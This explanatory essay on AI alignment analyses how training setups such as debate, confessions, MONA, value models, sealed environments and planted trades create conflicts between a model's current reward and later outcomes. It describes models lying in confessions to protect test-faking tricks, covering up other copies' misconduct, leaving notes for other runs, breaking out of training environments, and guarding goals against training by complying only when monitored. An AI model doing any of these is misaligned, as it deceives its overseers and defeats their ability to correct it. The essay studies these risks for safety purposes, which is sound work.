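Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a judge rewards the winner, doesn't necessarily create more of these conflicts. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and a model gives its opponent's reward a weight of w. The model values winning at 1 and losing at w, so it tries to win if w is less than 1. Debate alone therefore doesn't penalize a mild concern for other copies. It could do so if the best way to win were to expose a trick that other copies use to get reward, since the judge might then stop the trick from working.

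### Training on live use

Developers could also train a model on the work it does for real users. If a company kept the same repository from one task to the next, reworking the code could make a later agent's task easier, and a maintainer would have to work with the resulting code. In the repair task described earlier, reworking the date-handling code lowered the reward by 0.06 and helped nobody, because the developers deleted the container. If the code had stayed in use, the reward would have conflicted with the later benefit of the rework.

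The number of conflicts also depends on how the company collects feedback. Rewarding responses that users immediately approve of would add conflicts with their later welfare, as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o may have done. Waiting a month and rewarding code that is still in use would instead favor code that lasts.

Goals can also spread between copies of a model during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy might take up an ambitious goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it to others through shared memory. If nobody trains the model on that work, the copy loses no reward by spending time on the goal. If the company does train on it and scores each copy separately, the copy would lose reward for neglecting its assigned task.

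### Confessing in a separate episode

Some developers have tried asking a model, after it finishes a task, to report honestly what it did, including any cheating. They reward this "confession" separately. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so the confession counts as a separate episode even when it appears in the same transcript as the task.

Take a model that has found a way to fake passing tests, with these invented numbers:

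- The trick would add 0.3 to the reward on each of 1,000 later tasks.
- The model believes that a confession has a 10 percent chance of leading developers to fix the tests.
- An honest confession earns 1. A false one earns 0 if the grader catches it, which happens 80 percent of the time, and 1 otherwise.

Lying lowers present reward by an average of 0.8 and protects 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 30 in later reward. A model trying to maximize only the current episode's reward confesses, while one that also gives later reward a weight of w lies if 30w > 0.8, or w > 0.027. Training then penalizes the lie, so asking for a confession could expose even a small weight on later episodes.

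This works only if the grader can detect a lie. If it has no information about the trick, a denial might earn full reward. The confession's separate reward also matters, because if the developers combined it with the task reward and deducted points for admitted cheating, lying could earn the most reward within a single episode.

If the developers never use confessions to fix their tests, there is no conflict under the formal definition. But the model might still predict that they will. It could then lose reward by lying to protect a trick that was never at risk.

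Confessions can also create a conflict for a model that wants to be deployed, because admitting misconduct might lead developers to withdraw it. Redwood Research describes a similar problem when one copy of a model monitors another. A copy that wants only its own reward would report misconduct, while one that wants to stay deployed might cover it up.

### Longer episodes

In a longer episode, the reward reflects more of an action's consequences. In the simulated shop described earlier, buying a refrigerator lowers the final balance if fewer than 200 days remain. If the same shop carried over into the next run, the purchase would present a conflict on about 55 percent of the days in a one-year simulation, but only 5.5 percent in a ten-year simulation.

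Lengthening episodes does little to change how training treats goals that reach much further ahead. Carlsmith points out that a month-long episode doesn't directly pressure a model to care about distant galaxies in five trillion years. It still penalizes a model that gives up reward this month to benefit those galaxies. But he suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them.

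In June 2026, one safety researcher said that reinforcement learning was then running over a week at most. Taylor and Taylor (2026), who lead the company General Reasoning, explain in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* that waiting longer for a reward makes training harder because the model keeps changing while long attempts are still running. In their experience, training can normally tolerate an attempt from a version up to eight updates old. If each update took an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, a reward that arrived after 30 days would be for the work of a model 720 updates old.

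They propose using a value model, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Training can then update the model before the attempt ends. In a simple version, the credit for an action is:

r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the two V terms are the value model's estimates of future reward after and before the action. General Reasoning simulates a year of betting on football matches. Suppose an agent in this simulation spends £1,000 on data that will bring in £3,000 by the end of the season. If the value model predicts this correctly, the purchase gets a credit of 2,000. If it predicts only £600, the credit is −400, and training penalizes a good investment.

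By Carlsmith's definition, a year-long task trained this way may contain much shorter episodes. An update in the first week uses a prediction about month ten. What actually happens in month ten comes too late to change that update, though it can improve the value model for later ones. A developer could advertise training on year-long tasks even though actual rewards are credited only to actions from the previous few days.

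### Rewarding predicted results

People can supply predictions too. In Carlsmith's example, supervisors reward decisions they expect to be profitable. This takes far less time than running many year-long episodes, and if the predictions are good, the rewards don't conflict with later profits.

Random errors would mostly cause conflicts in close cases. Let d be the true difference in value between two decisions, and s the standard deviation of the error in the supervisors' estimate of that difference. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that they prefer the worse decision is:

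Φ(−d / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 16 percent when d equals s and about 2 percent when d is twice s.

Blind spots are harder to deal with, because they can lead supervisors to reward the worse decision every time. In Carlsmith's example, supervisors can tell that a model's decisions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether those decisions will also harm outsiders. A reward based on the actual results after three years could take any harm into account.

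This kind of training could reduce the number of conflicts and still make dangerous goals more likely, because its purpose is to give the model a goal that extends past the episode. If the supervisors can't tell several such goals apart, they may instill the wrong one. According to Carlsmith, developers arguably already try to instill such goals in some current safety training, as when they train a model not to help with a bomb even if it wouldn't go off for decades.

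The model might instead learn to please its supervisors. Carlsmith thinks this helps less when the supervisors judge well and are hard to manipulate. A model that pursues long-term profit directly might then do as well or better, since it spends no effort working out what the supervisors want to see.

### Approval for each step

MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues described earlier, goes in the opposite direction by shortening the episode to a single step. The reward for a step can include an overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on where they expect the action to lead, so the actual later results don't affect the update.

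This can create conflicts that ordinary training on the same task doesn't contain. In a hypothetical coding task, an agent first chooses a plan and then carries it out. One plan includes a trick that earns a high score on the second step but produces bad code, while another, more careful plan produces the best code.

| First step | Score on first step | Score on second step | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | First step with approval |
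|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick plan | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Careful plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Plan with the trick | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favors the trick because it earns the highest total score, so an agent that cares about the second step's score has no conflict. If training counted only the first step's score, the quick plan would win, and either way of preparing for the second step would score 0.2 less. With approval, the careful plan wins, and the trick scores 0.4 less.

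Approval therefore removes the conflict for an agent that cares about good code and creates one for an agent that wants a high score on the second step. Farquhar and colleagues intend this effect. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer understands and approves of.

A step-by-step method could produce many such conflicts, since in most long tasks the next step depends on the current one. These conflicts would mainly test whether a model cares about the next few steps. A model that cares only about the distant future might have no reason to prefer the trick.

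Redwood Research suggests that developers could set the approval to zero for deployed work. A model that had learned to pursue only the credit for each action would then work toward the final reward like any other model. Such a model might be safer because no single action is likely to be enough to take control from people. Redwood Research also notes that some training methods limit how much any one action can change the model, which may accidentally make the best choice for one action differ from the best choice for the whole episode.

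### Closing off the outside world

OpenAI has tightened its training environments since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed its network so that one compromised job couldn't reach the internet by itself.

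In October, OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without live internet access because of current limits in alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes keeping models in sealed environments during research as the first of several layers of protection.

Closing a channel between runs removes the conflicts that depend on it. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents left notes for other runs. An agent that can't do this can't give up its own reward to help other runs that way. If it also knows the channel is closed, it has no reason to try.

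A model that wants reward for all its copies could keep that goal without hiding it, because the goal would rarely lower its score. The two researchers who expect more conflicts make this point about isolated environments in general. This point isn't a good reason to connect training to the internet, where agents can harm other people. Developers could instead let several copies interact inside a sealed environment, which would preserve some of the conflicts and contain the damage.

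Monitoring may add conflicts if developers deduct reward for the behavior it detects. A model that wants more reward in future episodes might try to alter a grader, influence which tasks come next, or leave clues for later copies. If an attempt takes almost no effort and a monitor catches 5 percent of attempts, deducting 1 from the reward for each one caught would raise the average reward lost per attempt from about 0 to 0.05.

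OpenAI's August account says the company is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behavior in more situations. It also describes a monitoring system that alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Pausing stops the behavior but doesn't necessarily penalize it, since the interrupted attempt might never be used to update the model.

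### Planting the trade

Developers can also create conflicts on purpose. Carlsmith, for example, proposes letting a model trade present gold coins for future ones and training it not to. He would do this before the model has situational awareness, when it doesn't know enough to behave well just to protect its goals. Developers could build similar tasks to penalize a model for neglecting its work to pursue knowledge or power.

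Carlsmith considers the range of possible goals the most serious obstacle. A trade involving coins does not address a model that has come to value influence, and developers may not think of every goal that happens to earn high reward. They also may not know when situational awareness begins, which could be early because pretraining text contains much of what a model would need to know about how companies train AI. A model could also develop a long-term goal afterward, for example while reflecting on what it really wants.

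The trade itself may make the model more aware of its training, because developers have to tell it that there will be a later episode to offer coins there. They could present that episode as the second round of a game, but the model might still learn how its training is organized from many such tasks.

### Refusing the trade

Carlsmith raises the main objection to relying on planted trades, which is that a situationally aware model may refuse them to protect its goals. Suppose a model can give up one coin now for ten later, a net gain of nine, and expects to collect a million coins in the future if training leaves its goal unchanged. It should refuse the trade if the resulting update would reduce that total by more than nine coins, or 0.0009 percent. A model that expected only 100 future coins could accept a reduction of up to 9 percent.

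If models reason this way, planted trades would work best against modest goals and worst against ambitious ones, which are more dangerous. Developers could add thousands of these trades to the data without producing any penalties.

The model's good behavior wouldn't show why it refused. OpenAI notes in a post on reward-seeking that a model may want a grader's approval for its own sake, or may want to avoid modification and protect some other goal.

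But goal-guarding takes skill. The model has to recognize that it is in training, understand how an update would affect it, and act on that understanding consistently. If it fails to guard its goal in a fraction e of conflicts, the chance that it gets through n conflicts without a mistake is:

(1 − e)^n

If a model fails to guard its goals in 1 percent of conflicts, and the failures are independent, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 conflicts without a failure and a 0.004 percent chance of getting through 1,000. More conflicts can therefore put more training pressure even on a model that usually guards its goals, though ten failures in 1,000 conflicts might not change it much.

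The model can also lose reward while trying to guard its goals. It might mistake training for real use, deliberately perform badly in a way that backfires, or avoid cheating that would have earned reward. Thinking about whether to reveal a goal also uses tokens.

Guarding may be especially hard for a model that wants reward for its other copies, because it can get some during training, for example by lying in a confession to protect another copy. A model that wants vast resources in the distant future usually has nothing to gain by acting during training, so it may find waiting easier.

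### What a penalty would teach

When training penalizes a model for trading present reward for later outcomes, the model could come to care less about later episodes, or it could keep its goal and get better at protecting it. Either change would raise its reward. The sales model trained by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, for example, kept its planted goal and learned to comply when monitored.

The two researchers nevertheless think that training is more likely to produce a model that cares only about the current episode. For models that seek reward, in deployments in the near future, they give these credences:

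| Type of reward seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Cares only about reward in the current episode | 55% |
| Cares about reward in other episodes and guards that goal | 25% |
| Cares about reward in other episodes without guarding that goal | 20% |

They doubt that models will be good at goal-guarding soon, and they expect at least some interaction between training episodes. They also think a model's concept of itself is easy to change, so a model that wants reward for all its copies might need only a small update to want it just for the current one. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, which they cite as weak evidence that models don't always identify with all their copies.

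Their main reason for taking the 25 percent seriously is that developers also select models by testing them. A model that guards its goals is more likely to hide signs of misbehavior and pass these tests. One that pursues only current reward loses nothing if developers later decide not to deploy it, so it may be easier to catch.

These credences are judgments, and they leave out models that don't seek reward. Adding conflicts should mainly reduce the 20 percent, because models in that group would act on their wider goal and lose reward. The more important question is whether they would end up in the first group or the second, which researchers could study by penalizing a planted goal and testing whether it survives.

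### Changes to watch for

Each of the following changes would affect the number of conflicts for at least one later outcome, though not necessarily how much pressure those conflicts put on a model's goals. Developers could report most of these changes without releasing their training data.

| Regime | Would raise the count | Would lower the count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Scoring a model on text that it writes for later models to learn from, which would add reinforcement learning to this stage | Nothing, since the count is already zero by design |
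| Preference training | More advice in the data; more weight on users' immediate approval | Ratings given after the outcome; graders who predict outcomes well |
| Automatically checked tasks | Repositories that carry over between tasks; separate scores for agents on a shared project; confessions with their own reward | A fresh container for every attempt; one reward for a whole project; graders that also score maintainability |
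| Agent environments | Memory that outlasts the period the reward covers; training on live systems; credit for one step at a time; deductions for trying to influence other runs; planted trades | Training without internet access; resetting shared stores between runs; rewards that cover a longer period; accurate value models |
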